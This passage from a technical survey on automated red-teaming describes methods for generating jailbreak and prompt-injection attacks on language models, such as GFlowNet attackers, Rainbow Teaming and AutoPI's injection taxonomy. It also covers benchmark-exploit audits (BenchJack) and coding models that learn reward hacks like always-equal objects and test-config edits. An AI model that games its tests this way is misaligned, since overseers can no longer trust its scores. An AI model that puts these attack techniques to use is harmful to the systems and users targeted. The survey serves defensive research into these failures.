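| Flow training only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 43.6% |
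| Flow training, then imitation | 85.2% | 27.4% | 66.6% |

The reinforcement-learning attacker wrote almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt worked on only one of the ten other models Lee and colleagues tried. The two-stage attacker succeeded on all ten, at rates from 23 to 77 percent. Its attacks also made better training data. They succeeded only 3.8 percent of the time against a version of Gemma trained to refuse them, but more than 80 percent of the time against versions trained on the other methods' attacks.

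The zeros for the curiosity bonus may reflect its fixed weights, which had also caused trouble on other well-defended targets, so they don't show that novelty rewards fail in general. The choice of classifier also matters, because sampling in proportion to a wrong reward spends some of the attacker's effort on the classifier's errors. When Lee and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier for the reward, it gave several of Llama 2's plain refusals scores between 0.72 and 0.96. Llama-Guard, a classifier built to judge the safety of conversations, scored the same refusals at 0.02 or below.

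### How a bad estimate of Z brings collapse back

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trace the remaining collapse partly to the estimate $Z_\theta$. Suppose this estimate is 0.5 instead of 2.4 in the three-loophole example. The first loophole now gives $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, which is below its reward, so training makes it more likely even though the exploiter already overuses it. The products for the other two loopholes are also below their rewards, so training reinforces whatever is in the batch, which is mostly the common loophole. These errors would cancel out in a very large sample of fresh attempts, but Kwon and colleagues used batches of 12. In a separate test on generating molecules, trajectory balance failed to converge when the estimate started at 0 and converged when it started at 10.

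Their solution compares two attacks at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1, x_2;\theta) = \left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_1)}{\pi_\theta(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2$$

$Z$ cancels because it appears on both sides of the comparison. If the loss is zero for every pair, the probabilities are proportional to reward, and since they must sum to 1, the policy is $R(x)/Z$.

Rewards are also noisy because a target can respond differently to the same attack each time, and a comparison of two attacks contains the noise of both. Kwon and colleagues therefore ignore pairs whose log-rewards differ by less than a threshold, 0.5 in their main settings. In the three-loophole example, this drops the comparison between the loopholes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, whose log-rewards differ by 0.11. Both log-rewards differ from the third by more than 0.5, so the comparisons with the third loophole determine the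 ratio between the first two. The optimum stays the same as long as a chain of comparisons connects every pair.

Gibberish is another source of noise, because classifiers often give it scores of 0.2 or 0.3. Lee and colleagues' second factor suppresses gibberish but also biases the attacker toward text the starting model already tends to produce. Kwon and colleagues replace that factor with a pass-or-fail rule that gives an attack almost no reward if the average log-probability of its seven least likely tokens is too low.

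The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the attacker and its instruction-tuned version as the target. Each method generated 1,024 attacks, and a clustering program grouped similar successes to count unique ones. Stable-GFlowNet found 134 unique attacks with a success rate of 92.6 percent, averaged over three runs. Ordinary trajectory balance had a slightly higher success rate, 93.8 percent, but found about 18 unique attacks, and a reinforcement-learning attacker found three.

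Most of that gain did not come from removing $Z$, as tests of the separate parts show:

| Version | Unique attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, starting-model factor | 14 | not given |
| Trajectory balance, pass-or-fail fluency rule | 67 | 85.8% |
| Pairwise loss, same rule | 108 | 82.9% |
| Batch average in place of $Z$, same rule | 106 | 91.4% |
| Pairwise loss, same rule, small differences ignored | 121 | 92.2% |

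Changing the fluency rule alone raised the number of unique attacks from 14 to 67. Removing $Z$ added about 40, and ignoring small differences added 13 more. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the batch average works about as well as comparing pairs. The two losses differ only by a constant factor, because the average squared gap between pairs is twice the variance. The 8.5-point gap between their success rates therefore probably reflects differences between runs, which makes the gain of 13 unique attacks uncertain.

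Stable-GFlowNet also did better than trajectory balance on other measures. Two other clustering programs sorted its attacks into 81 and 88 groups, compared with 18 and 15 for trajectory balance. A classifier found that its attacks covered seven categories of harm, compared with four for trajectory balance, though violent crime was still the most common. Its attacks worked 22.5 percent of the time on a target trained to refuse trajectory balance's attacks, while trajectory balance's attacks worked 0.03 percent of the time on a target trained to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's.

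### Testing the claim of breadth

Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) replicated Lee and colleagues' two-stage method in Turkish and English and found less variety than the original study. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack Gemma 3 4B. The trained attacker succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for an attacker that had only imitated example attacks. The average similarity between its attacks was 0.54, compared with 0.62 for the imitator. They did not compare the method with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether flow training caused the increase in variety.

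Ozcam and colleagues acknowledge that 0.54 is still high but argue that the strong attacks make up for it. That argument doesn't hold when the aim is coverage. The Turkish attacks were more alike than the English ones, and they lost much of their success on a larger Gemma model, while the English attacks kept theirs.

Average similarity can also miss a collapse. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with Lee and colleagues' work, reports that attackers trained with both stages could score well on embedding distance while concentrating on a few kinds of harm. Three of the sample prompts reword one request to find a person's home address. When the researchers trained a target to refuse these attackers' prompts, a version of the method that also changes the target during the search still got past it 31.28 percent of the time. Against a target trained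 to refuse the modified version's prompts, the original method succeeded 0.07 percent of the time.

The formula allows this kind of concentration because it sets the probability of each text, while coverage counts loopholes. If two loopholes both have a reward of 1.0, but 1,000 wordings exploit the first and only ten exploit the second, a perfectly trained policy uses the first in 99 percent of its successes. The three-loophole example does not show this problem because it gives each loophole a single text.

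Loopholes that the exploiter has never reached are a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues object that proportional sampling gives an attacker no incentive to look for new kinds of attack and depends on a starting collection such as the 3,003 prompts, which they call a "chicken and egg" dilemma. In the toy target with ten loopholes, suppose that each gives a reward of 1.0 and the exploiter uses only three, each a third of the time. If $Z_\theta$ is 3, then $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, which equals the reward, so the loss is zero on every successful attempt. Training appears to have converged perfectly even though seven loopholes are missing, and $Z_\theta$ is the total reward of only the loopholes found. Whitammer and colleagues' guarantee requires that training can sample every text, a condition that a language model meets only technically.

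The method does quickly raise the probability of a rare text once it trains on that text, because the loss is large. For example, if someone adds a text for a fourth loophole that the exploiter would write once in a billion attempts, $Z_\theta\,\pi_\theta(x)$ is $3 \times 10^{-9}$ while the reward is 1.0, so the loss on that text is about 385.

Zhao and colleagues' objection doesn't mean that search with a novelty bonus is always better. In Lee and colleagues' experiment against Llama 2 7B, the flow-trained attacker and the curiosity attacker started from the same 3,003 prompts. The first stage of flow training collected 9,021 attacks that passed the two thresholds, and the curiosity attacker collected none. Some of the flow-trained attacker's advantage may come from its stored attacks and varied sampling temperature, which aren't part of the trajectory-balance objective. Kwon and colleagues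 store an attack only if its similarity to those already stored is below 0.4, which is itself a novelty rule.

The starting collection still matters. Ozcam and colleagues found that the one Lee and colleagues had assembled was mostly hate speech, with many near-duplicates. They removed similar prompts and added 600 of their own that used manipulation, and the results improved in both languages.

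## Archives and checklists of exploit types

Training methods maintain variety through the probabilities an exploiter gives to different attacks, so further training can erase it. A search can instead store exploits by type in an *archive* and start new attempts from them. A rare exploit then stays available even if the exploiter would almost never write it unprompted. The simplest archive is a checklist of exploit types that the search works through in order.

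Archive methods come from evolutionary computation, which improves a population of candidates, such as programs or texts, by copying some of them with small changes called *mutations*. Usually the candidates with the highest scores, or *fitness*, get copied. This reduces the variety in the population, much as reinforcement learning reduces the variety of exploits an exploiter produces.

### Searching for novelty alone

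In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed ignoring the score. Their *novelty search* copies the candidates whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already seen. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, define the novelty of a candidate $x$ as its average distance to the $k$ nearest behaviours:

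$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest behaviour in the current population or in an archive of earlier behaviours. The standard test is a simulated robot in a maze, and the robot's behaviour is the point where it stops. Suppose earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $k$ is 2. A robot that stops at (1, 1) has a novelty of 1, and one that stops at (5, 0) has a novelty of 4.5.

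The mazes have dead ends close to the goal. Scoring robots by their remaining distance to the goal favors those that enter the dead ends over those that first move away from the goal to reach the correct route. Researchers in evolutionary computation call such a score *deceptive*. Novelty search did much better in these mazes than searching by distance. Once many robots have stopped in a dead end, stopping there is no longer novel, so the search moves on.

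Exploit search can be deceptive in the same way. When a coding agent has rewritten only part of a test script, the script is usually broken, so every test fails. A search guided by the share of tests passed would discard the partial rewrite and keep honest programs that pass a few tests, even though the finished rewrite would pass every test.

Woolley and Stanley had earlier studied Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by picking the ones they like. Its users produced a recognisable skull in 74 generations without planning to. When the researchers made that skull the goal of an automatic search using the same evolutionary algorithm, 20 runs of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it. The pictures that led to the skull did not look much like skulls, so a search that rewarded resemblance discarded them.

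Novelty search works well in a maze partly because a robot can stop in only a limited number of places. In *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019), Jundt and Helmuth applied it to writing short programs, where the space of behaviours is much larger. They defined a program's behaviour as its outputs on 100 or more test cases. If each output is yes or no, 100 cases allow $2^{100}$ behaviours, or about $10^{30}$, while a run of 300 generations of 1,000 programs can sample at most 300,000. Such a search can keep finding new behaviours indefinitely without getting closer to a correct program. In 100 runs per problem, novelty search solved only two of nine problems.

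Jundt and Helmuth then selected programs for both novelty and correctness. Their method chooses each parent by going through a shuffled list of criteria and keeping only the programs that do best on each. Half the criteria measure whether a program gets one test case right, and the other half measure how few other programs give the same answer. This worked about as well as the same method without the novelty criteria after 300 generations, and significantly better after 1,000. Woolley and Stanley had a person guide novelty search by picking promising robots from a screen, which solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone.

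### MAP-Elites on a grid of six cells

Another way to keep novelty search focused is to decide in advance which differences matter. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune did this in MAP-Elites, published in 2015. The user picks a few features and divides each into categories or ranges, which together form a grid. Each cell stores its *elite*, the best candidate found so far with that combination of features. Researchers call this kind of method *quality-diversity* search.

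Suppose a program grades essays from 0 to 1, and we want to find essays that get a higher grade than they deserve. The fitness of an essay is its grade minus the grade a teacher would give it. One axis of the grid is the trick that the essay uses: padding, invented sources or praise for the grader. The other is its length, short or long. The search starts with three essays: a long padded one that scores 0.30, a short one with invented sources that scores 0.20, and a short one with praise that scores 0.10. It then repeats four operations:

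1. Pick one of the stored essays at random.
2. Mutate it, for example by swapping some padding for an invented source.
3. Score the new essay and work out which cell it belongs to.
4. Store it if that cell is empty or holds an essay with a lower score. Otherwise discard it.

| Round | Essay copied | Cell of the new essay | New score | Cell held | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Padding, long | Sources, long | 0.50 | Nothing | Stored |
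| 2 | Sources, long | Sources, short | 0.40 | 0.20 | Replaces the old essay |
| 3 | Padding, long | Padding, long | 0.25 | 0.30 | Discarded |
| 4 | Praise, short | Praise, long | 0.05 | Nothing | Stored |

After four rounds, five of the six cells are full. A search that kept only its best essay would now hold the long one with invented sources. That essay descends from the padded one, which was a *stepping stone*, a candidate useful mainly for what its descendants become.

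A full cell may not contain an exploit, because an empty cell accepts any essay, including one that hardly fools the grader. In the fourth round, the five full cells contain three exploits if an exploit must score at least 0.20. Reports on such a search should give both the number of full cells and the number of exploits.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses MAP-Elites to find prompts that make language models give unsafe replies. Its 100-cell grid crosses ten categories of risk, such as criminal planning and self-harm, with ten styles of attack, such as role play and false authority.

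In each round, the software picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a cell for the new prompt to fill, favouring cells whose current prompt works poorly. A *mutator* model, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its attack style. The software discards the result if its wording is too close to the original, which happened about 24 percent of the time. Otherwise the target model answers the new prompt. A judge model compares this answer with the target's answer to the cell's current prompt, and the software keeps the prompt that drew the less safe answer.

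Standard MAP-Elites generates a candidate and then works out its cell. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell first, so they don't need a classifier to sort the prompts, and the mutator can't leave out whole categories. They also have the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one. Language models' comparisons match human judgements more often than their scores do, and once a prompt gets the maximum score on a fixed scale, a better one can't score higher.

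After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 classified the replies to about 92 percent of the stored prompts as unsafe for two Llama models, and 98 percent for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Since each cell holds one prompt, this success rate is also the share of cells with a working attack, if the prompts match their cells' labels. A second classifier, Llama Guard, checked whether each reply fell into the cell's risk category and gave similar results. Neither classifier checked whether the prompts matched their cells' attack styles.

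Comparisons with simpler versions suggest that the stored prompts were useful starting points for new ones. The search worked less well when every prompt was written from scratch, or when prompts were mutated only within their own cells. Samvelyan and colleagues also searched for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, using a grid of topic, question word and length. This search filled 97 percent of the cells, compared with 90 percent when every question was written from scratch.

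The grid doesn't guarantee variety by itself. Removing the similarity filter raised the success rate from 92 to 99 percent, so the archive would look better to someone who counted only working cells. But the stored prompts shared much more wording, because the search put the same strong prompts in many cells. Their self-BLEU score rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

The archives are also specific to the models they were built against. Prompts found against Llama 2 worked on Mistral 7B 64 percent of the time, but prompts found against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1 percent of the time. A grid filled against a weak model therefore gives little evidence of which cells can be filled against a stronger one.

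Verifier errors can also fill cells. Another experiment searched for prompts that make a model help with cyberattacks, using a grid of ten attack tactics and ten ranges of prompt length. The verifier counted every prompt in every archive as a success. Human experts agreed on 92 to 94 percent of the prompts for two of the target models and 80 percent for the other two.

### More prompts per cell, or strategies instead of prompts

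Han and colleagues extended this method in *Ruby Teaming* (2024) with a memory of earlier attempts. In *RainbowPlus* (2025), Dang, Ngo and Hy regard that as an incremental improvement. They object to the rule of one prompt per cell because each replacement discards a prompt that later ones could have built on. RainbowPlus keeps every prompt to which a judge model assigns more than a 60 percent chance of having drawn an unsafe reply. It scores prompts because comparing each new one with everything in a crowded cell would take too long.

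RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 different prompts against the model Ministral 8B in 1,000 rounds, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Both methods use the same two axes, so RainbowPlus gained more examples of each listed type, about 104 per cell. The two methods had similar variety scores, about 0.84 on a scale where 1 means no shared wording. But Dang and colleagues scored only the strongest RainbowPlus prompt from each cell, because scoring all the prompts would have taken too much computation. The variety of the other ten thousand or so is unknown.

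Even with only the strongest prompt per cell, RainbowPlus had a much higher success rate than Rainbow Teaming. On one of six starting collections, the rates against Ministral were 95.55 percent for RainbowPlus and 54.36 percent for Rainbow Teaming. On another, against Gemma 2 9B, they were 89.04 and 2.84 percent. Rainbow Teaming did far better in its developers' own tests, which used different targets and twice as many rounds, so the size of the gap probably depends on the set-up.

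*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves strategies instead of finished prompts. Each candidate combines a strategy, such as a hypothetical scenario, with a text encoding, such as a simple cipher, and a program builds the prompt from templates. The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges. The targets were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small coding model without dedicated safety training.

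This search filled only 36 cells, or 17 percent, and stopped filling new ones around generation 20 of 30. Mitra takes this plateau as a sign that the budget was large enough to explore the space. But the grid would look the same if some cells were impossible to fill, since templates wrapped around a single placeholder request may not produce every length, or if the search missed cells it could have reached with more than 30 candidates per generation.

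Some filled cells hold prompts that failed. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no prompt in the archive got the model to comply, and the best scored 0.4, the mark for an ambiguous reply. The judge was a simple program that looked for refusal phrases, and Mitra estimates from 50 hand-checked replies that it was wrong about 12 percent of the time. The archive was still informative about combinations of techniques. For GPT-4o-mini, a cipher combined with a hypothetical scenario scored 0.8, while encoding alone got only ambiguous replies from most models.

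### Trying every entry on a published list

A search can try each exploit type on a list instead of evolving prompts toward empty cells. Damianakis and Psounis do this in AutoPI, using the same taxonomy of prompt injections that they use to measure coverage. The taxonomy's six classes correspond to steps in how a model is thought to process text. For example, obfuscation makes the text hard to read, structural spoofing changes who seems to have written it, and social engineering gives the model a reason to obey.

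For each scenario, AutoPI first tries one ready-made injection, then goes through the 132 sub-techniques. For each one, a language model receives a definition of the sub-technique, usually with an example, along with the user's task and the attacker's goal, and writes one short injection. If the attempt fails, a judge model reads the record of what the target did and classifies the failure, for instance as the target treating the injection as mere data. The first model uses this diagnosis to write up to three more injections with the same sub-technique. The search makes at most $1 + 132 + 3 \times 132 = 529$ attempts per scenario and moves to the next scenario as soon as one succeeds.

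The table compares AutoPI with three rival attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 949 scenarios, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The coverage figures count successes from long runs in which the rivals had extra attempts. The last column shows results when each attacker is limited to the computing power that AutoPI's full sweep used.

| Attacker | Techniques that worked (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Scenarios broken |
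|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 78 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, refining the ready-made injection | 20 | 35 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 38 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 | Not run on all scenarios |

The full sweep covered 91 percent of the techniques, and no rival covered more than 65 percent. Even without the follow-up attempts, the sweep covered 26 techniques with 230 successes, while the rivals had up to 788 successes each. The rivals relied heavily on a few methods, and more than 99 percent of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority.

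Damianakis and Psounis also cite a result from Google DeepMind that supports working from a list. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one kind of structural spoofing, the model withstood the attempts in only 36 percent. The general attacker could presumably have used that technique too, but it didn't do so enough to find many of the weaknesses.

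AutoPI's results also show why a failed entry on a checklist is hard to interpret. Splitting the instruction into fragments, rewording it and appealing to emotion never worked for AutoPI's full sweep, but each worked for at least one rival, so the target was open to them and AutoPI had missed them. Judging by the counts, each of the 34 techniques worked for some attacker. Order matters too, because AutoPI stops at the first success and tries most forms of obfuscation late, which gives them fewer chances than the techniques at the front of the list.

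The list helped less against a stronger target. On 97 scenarios with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's full sweep succeeded on six, using nine of the 34 techniques. That was still the widest coverage of any attacker, but six successes are too few to tell whether the other 25 techniques are blocked or rarely work.

### Auditing benchmarks against eight kinds of flaw

A checklist can also describe flaws in a target instead of methods of attack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed past cases of AI agents cheating on benchmarks and grouped the causes into eight classes. They turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers and built BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent audits the benchmark.

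BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, and marks where the scoring program handles anything the tested agent controls. It then checks the benchmark against the eight classes, with help from programs that search code for risky patterns. Finally, it writes an exploit that aims for the highest score without solving any tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

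BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across ten popular benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each. On nine of them, the exploit passed almost every task. The table shows which classes of flaw made these exploits possible. Four benchmarks fall under two classes.

| Class of flaw | Benchmarks exploited through it |
|---|---|
| The agent and the scoring program share an environment | 4 |
| The scoring program trusts output that the agent can change | 4 |
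| The agent can reach the answers | 2 |
| The scoring program runs the agent's code or input | 2 |
| Scoring relies on loose text matching | 1 |
| The scoring logic has gaps | 1 |
| The agent's output can instruct a judging model | 0 |
| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | 0 |

The working exploits confirm the main flaws in each benchmark, but the rest of the 219 come from the coding agent's inspection, and Wang and colleagues note that some may not be exploitable on their own. Most flaws affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the total is a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to cheat. The classes with the most flaws were also not the most damaging. Relatively few flaws involved a shared environment, but a single one of these could make every task exploitable.

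BenchJack's exploit passed almost all 89 tasks in Terminal Bench, while Zeng and colleagues had listed only 47 as exploitable. BenchJack's exploit worked on more tasks because BenchJack examined the system that runs them all, while Zeng and colleagues' attackers worked on one task at a time. BenchJack's checklist also included checking whether the agent and the scoring program were separate.

### What a full grid can miss

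A full grid or a completed checklist shows that the search tried the listed types. How much of the failure space it covered depends on how well those types match the target's actual exploits, which nobody knows in advance.

If a designer sorts the toy target's ten loopholes by two yes-or-no features, the four cells might contain five, three, two and no loopholes. MAP-Elites would keep one exploit in each of the three cells that contain loopholes. The designer would see a grid 75 percent full and might keep searching the empty cell, even though the archive contained only 30 percent of the loopholes. An archive like RainbowPlus could store all ten, but its grid wouldn't show whether a cell with 100 prompts held five loopholes or 100 wordings of one.

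In Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse 1,200 prompts from 12 archives, after which only 0.3 percent of 300 prompts from three other archives still worked. A new search on the same grid then found prompts that worked in about 39 percent of the cells. The earlier archives had filled nearly all of these cells without finding every type of prompt that could work in them.

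Finer axes would separate more exploits, but each added axis multiplies the number of cells. A third axis with ten categories would turn Rainbow Teaming's 100 cells into 1,000. AutoPI uses one sub-technique per injection, although Damianakis and Psounis found that a typical hand-collected injection combines three techniques. Trying every set of three from the 132 sub-techniques would take 374,660 attempts per scenario, before any follow-ups. Many of these combinations would make no sense, but someone would have to filter them out.

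Some differences between exploits don't appear on any axis. In AutoPI, the benchmark sets the attacker's goal and where the injection appears, so the coverage figure doesn't measure weaknesses that depend on whether the text arrives in an email or on a web page. AutoPI also leaves out strings of meaningless characters found by numerical optimisation. BenchJack's classes come from known incidents, and Wang and colleagues checked that the classes covered every incident they had reviewed, but they would have had no reason to include a kind of flaw that had never come up.

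### Letting the search define its own types

A search can group the exploits it finds as it goes, instead of using fixed axes. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, sort attack prompts by similarity into species, without setting the number of species in advance. New prompts usually have parents from one species, but if the search stops improving, it combines parents from three different species. A species that goes seven generations without improving stops producing offspring.

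The result depends on how the software measures similarity and forms groups. Shelar and Desell tried two measures of similarity, the distance between embeddings from an encoder called MiniLM and a model's estimate of whether each of two prompts implies the other. They also tried two grouping rules. Under the *leader* rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to that species' best member. Under the *density* rule, it joins if it is close to any member that has enough close neighbours, which can link prompts in a chain whose two ends have nothing in common.

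They first applied each combination to the same 3,139 prompts, with the same distance threshold. They then ran ten searches with each combination, starting from 50 harmful questions and stopping after 2,000 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the prompts and answered them, and an OpenAI moderation model scored its answers.

| Measure and grouping rule | Species among the 3,139 prompts | Members off their species' topic | Species at the end of a search | Average score of the 50 best prompts |
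|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, leader | 356 | 0.14% | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embedding, density | 167 | 1.7% | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, leader | 463 | 6.6% | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication, density | 10 | 80.6% | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | – | – | – | 0.60 |

The last two columns give the median of the ten searches. The same prompts form anywhere from 10 to 463 species, depending on the grouping rule, so a species count is hard to interpret without knowing the rule. The score differences in the last column are also unreliable. Whichever similarity measure the search used, the uncertainty range for the difference between the two grouping rules includes zero. Among the 50 best prompts, variety fell during the search in every set-up. Two set-ups tied for the highest median score, and one of them ended with a median of two species, the larger of which held almost all the grouped prompts.

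The embedding measure with the density rule gave the best balance. At the end of its searches, 21 species had a best prompt that scored at least 0.9, and they covered 20 topics, which are subjects such as fraud or hacking. But prompts on 20 topics could all use the same trick. The dictionary that He, Wang and colleagues built in *PIPETTE* comes closer to grouping by method, but it needs extra model calls for every success.

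Learning the types takes a lot of computing time. Each search with species typically took 18 to 22 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so the 40 searches took roughly 720 to 880 processor-hours. The density rule also compares each new prompt with every earlier one, which makes about two million pairs for 2,000 prompts. The implication measure processes each pair twice, once in each direction, while the embedding measure encodes each prompt only once.

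Learned types also make searches hard to compare, because each search ends with its own list. Damianakis and Psounis chose a published taxonomy partly to avoid this. A learned type exists only once the search has found prompts for it, so it can't direct the search to untried exploits. An empty cell in a hand-written grid can do that if its label describes a real weakness.

A team can combine an archive with a checklist by keeping a category for exploits that fit no listed type, reading the exploits in it, and adding new types to the checklist. The team then has to recalculate earlier coverage figures against the longer checklist.

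## Closing found loopholes, varying the target and varying the exploiter

A search can also keep the exploiter's objective fixed and change the target, so that an exploit stops earning reward once the exploiter has found it. Suppose a training run on the toy target settles on loophole 1, and the designers then close it. A second run from the same starting model will succeed on 27 percent of its first attempts and will probably settle on loophole 2. After nine such runs, only one of the two rarest loopholes remains open. The exploiter will hit it about once in 200 attempts at first, but no common loophole is left to compete with it, so training makes it more likely from the first hit onward.

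Closing found loopholes between runs works best if each run starts from the original model. By the time the first run reaches a success rate of 99.9 percent, the exploiter uses each of the rarest loopholes only about once in 1,000 attempts. Continuing with that exploiter would make the last loopholes at least five times harder to find.

### Twenty agents against one goalkeeper

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tried this approach on a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Their employer, Electronic Arts, has people play against the game's computer-controlled goalkeeper to find ways of scoring that work too often. The researchers trained agents to do the same, each playing alone against the goalkeeper. Each agent had a human player's controls and could act only on every fifth frame, so that a person could repeat what it found.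 It earned a reward for each goal and smaller rewards for moving the puck toward the net and taking promising shots.

They first trained 20 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Nine ended up scoring with a snapshot (a quick forehand shot) from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven with a backhand shot from the right.

The researchers then trained agents one after another. When an agent finished training, they let it play until it had scored 100 goals, and recorded its average shooting position and its most common type of shot. If $z$ is a goal's shot type and position, the reward for the $i$-th agent is

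$$r_i(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if an earlier strategy has the same shot type and lies within 2 metres} \\ r(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule is a *mask*. The goalkeeper stays the same and the old strategy still scores, but the agent gets no reward for scoring that way. A strategy that scored on less than 10 percent of tries didn't go on the list, because the agent might have got stuck and a later agent might do better from the same spot.

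In two experiments with different seeds, the first ten agents found both of the original patterns and eight more. Ten agents took 14 hours on one computer with one graphics card, or 84 minutes each. An agent without the mask needed 16 to 152 minutes, so the extra strategies didn't come from extra computing time. One of the experiments continued to 30 agents and took 48 hours. Eleven of the 30 stayed below the 10 percent threshold, and only three of the last eleven passed it, so Fuchs and colleagues stopped there.

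Six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found by hand and that were still in this older version of the game. The study doesn't say how many exploits the testers knew about, so readers can't calculate a coverage rate. People also had to review the other strategies, because a high-scoring strategy may be one the designers intended.

The mask had gaps. One agent shot from two different places, depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots fell outside the circle around their average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for those shots. Some agents also learned to score without shooting, and the first version of the program missed these goals because it recorded only strategies that involved a shot.

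### Changing which hacks pay during training

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) changed the reward partway through a single training run. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests it passed in an incomplete test suite. The suite had three known loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, end early so that the tests report no failure, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. The researchers used a complete suite, which they kept out of training, to identify the hacks among the programs that passed.

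After about 180 training steps, around 40 percent of the model's attempts were hacks. The researchers copied the model at this point and continued training the copies under different rewards. For three of the copies, they closed two loopholes and left one open.

| Loophole left open | Loopholes closed | Attempts using the open loophole 60 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Object that equals anything | Early exit, configuration file | 61% |
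| Configuration file | Object that equals anything, early exit | 54% |
| Early exit | Object that equals anything, configuration file | 49% |

In each branch, the open loophole accounted for 85 to 91 percent of all hacks. This is weak evidence of mode collapse, because each branch had only one of the three known loopholes open. The remaining hacks must have passed in some other way, perhaps through cases that the incomplete test suite didn't cover.

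The branches do show that an exploiter can switch loopholes quickly. The original model took about 164 steps to start hacking regularly, while the copies moved to the remaining loophole within 60. When the researchers asked the model to explain how a hack worked, its explanations of the open loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using that loophole more. A team with several known exploits could therefore train one exploiter and branch it to collect examples of each. But Beigi and colleagues knew all three loopholes in advance, so their experiment doesn't test whether closing known loopholes uncovers unknown ones. The hockey experiment is better evidence for that, since nobody gave the agents a list of loopholes.

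### Repairing the target after each exploit

A mask removes the reward for an exploit but leaves the flaw in place. The hacker-fixer loop of Zhong and colleagues uses three AI agents to repair flaws during the search. The *hacker* tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts, and each later attempt starts with summaries of the earlier failures. If an attempt succeeds, the *fixer* reads the record of it and patches the verifier. The *solver* then tries to do the patched task honestly. If the solver passes, the loop keeps the patch. Otherwise, it discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong. The next hacker faces the repaired verifier and needs a different exploit. The loop ends when three attempts in a row fail or after ten rounds of attack.

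If the patches work, each exploit the loop records got past every earlier repair, so it counts as new under the same-repair rule. Restarting a hacker against an unchanged verifier doesn't guarantee that each exploit is new.

The researchers ran the loop on KernelBench, which scores graphics-chip code by its speed, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. They varied whether the hacker could read the verifier's code and whether the fixer could share general repairs with the other tasks, which all use the same verifier. Two stronger models then attacked the repaired verifiers without seeing the verifiers' code. The table shows how often they succeeded on one task, matrix multiplication.

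| Version of the loop | Hacker gave up in round | Gemini 3.1 Pro, using published exploits | Gemini 3.1 Pro, on its own | Claude Opus 4.7, on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | – | 62% | 76% | 61% |
| Code hidden, repairs not shared | 2 | 52% | 20% | 61% |
| Code hidden, repairs shared | 5 | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Code visible, repairs not shared | 8 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Code visible, repairs shared | Still finding exploits in round 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

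In the second row, the hacker gave up in round 2, although Opus could still cheat as often as before. The hacker's failure to find anything else reflected its own limits more than the state of the verifier. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar procedure for preparing training environments, in which the developers repaired the environments and reran a hacking agent until it could no longer exploit any of them. That agent may also have stopped finding exploits because of its own limits, so its failure doesn't show that the environments were secure.

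Sharing repairs spread the search over many tasks. The final verifier for the matrix task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. However, a task is not attacked in a round when it imports repairs, so Zhong and colleagues did not let any task import repairs two rounds in a row. This kept the search going on every task. They estimate that all their hardening runs and tests cost about $5,000 in model fees and also took about 48 hours on a machine with eight high-end GPUs.

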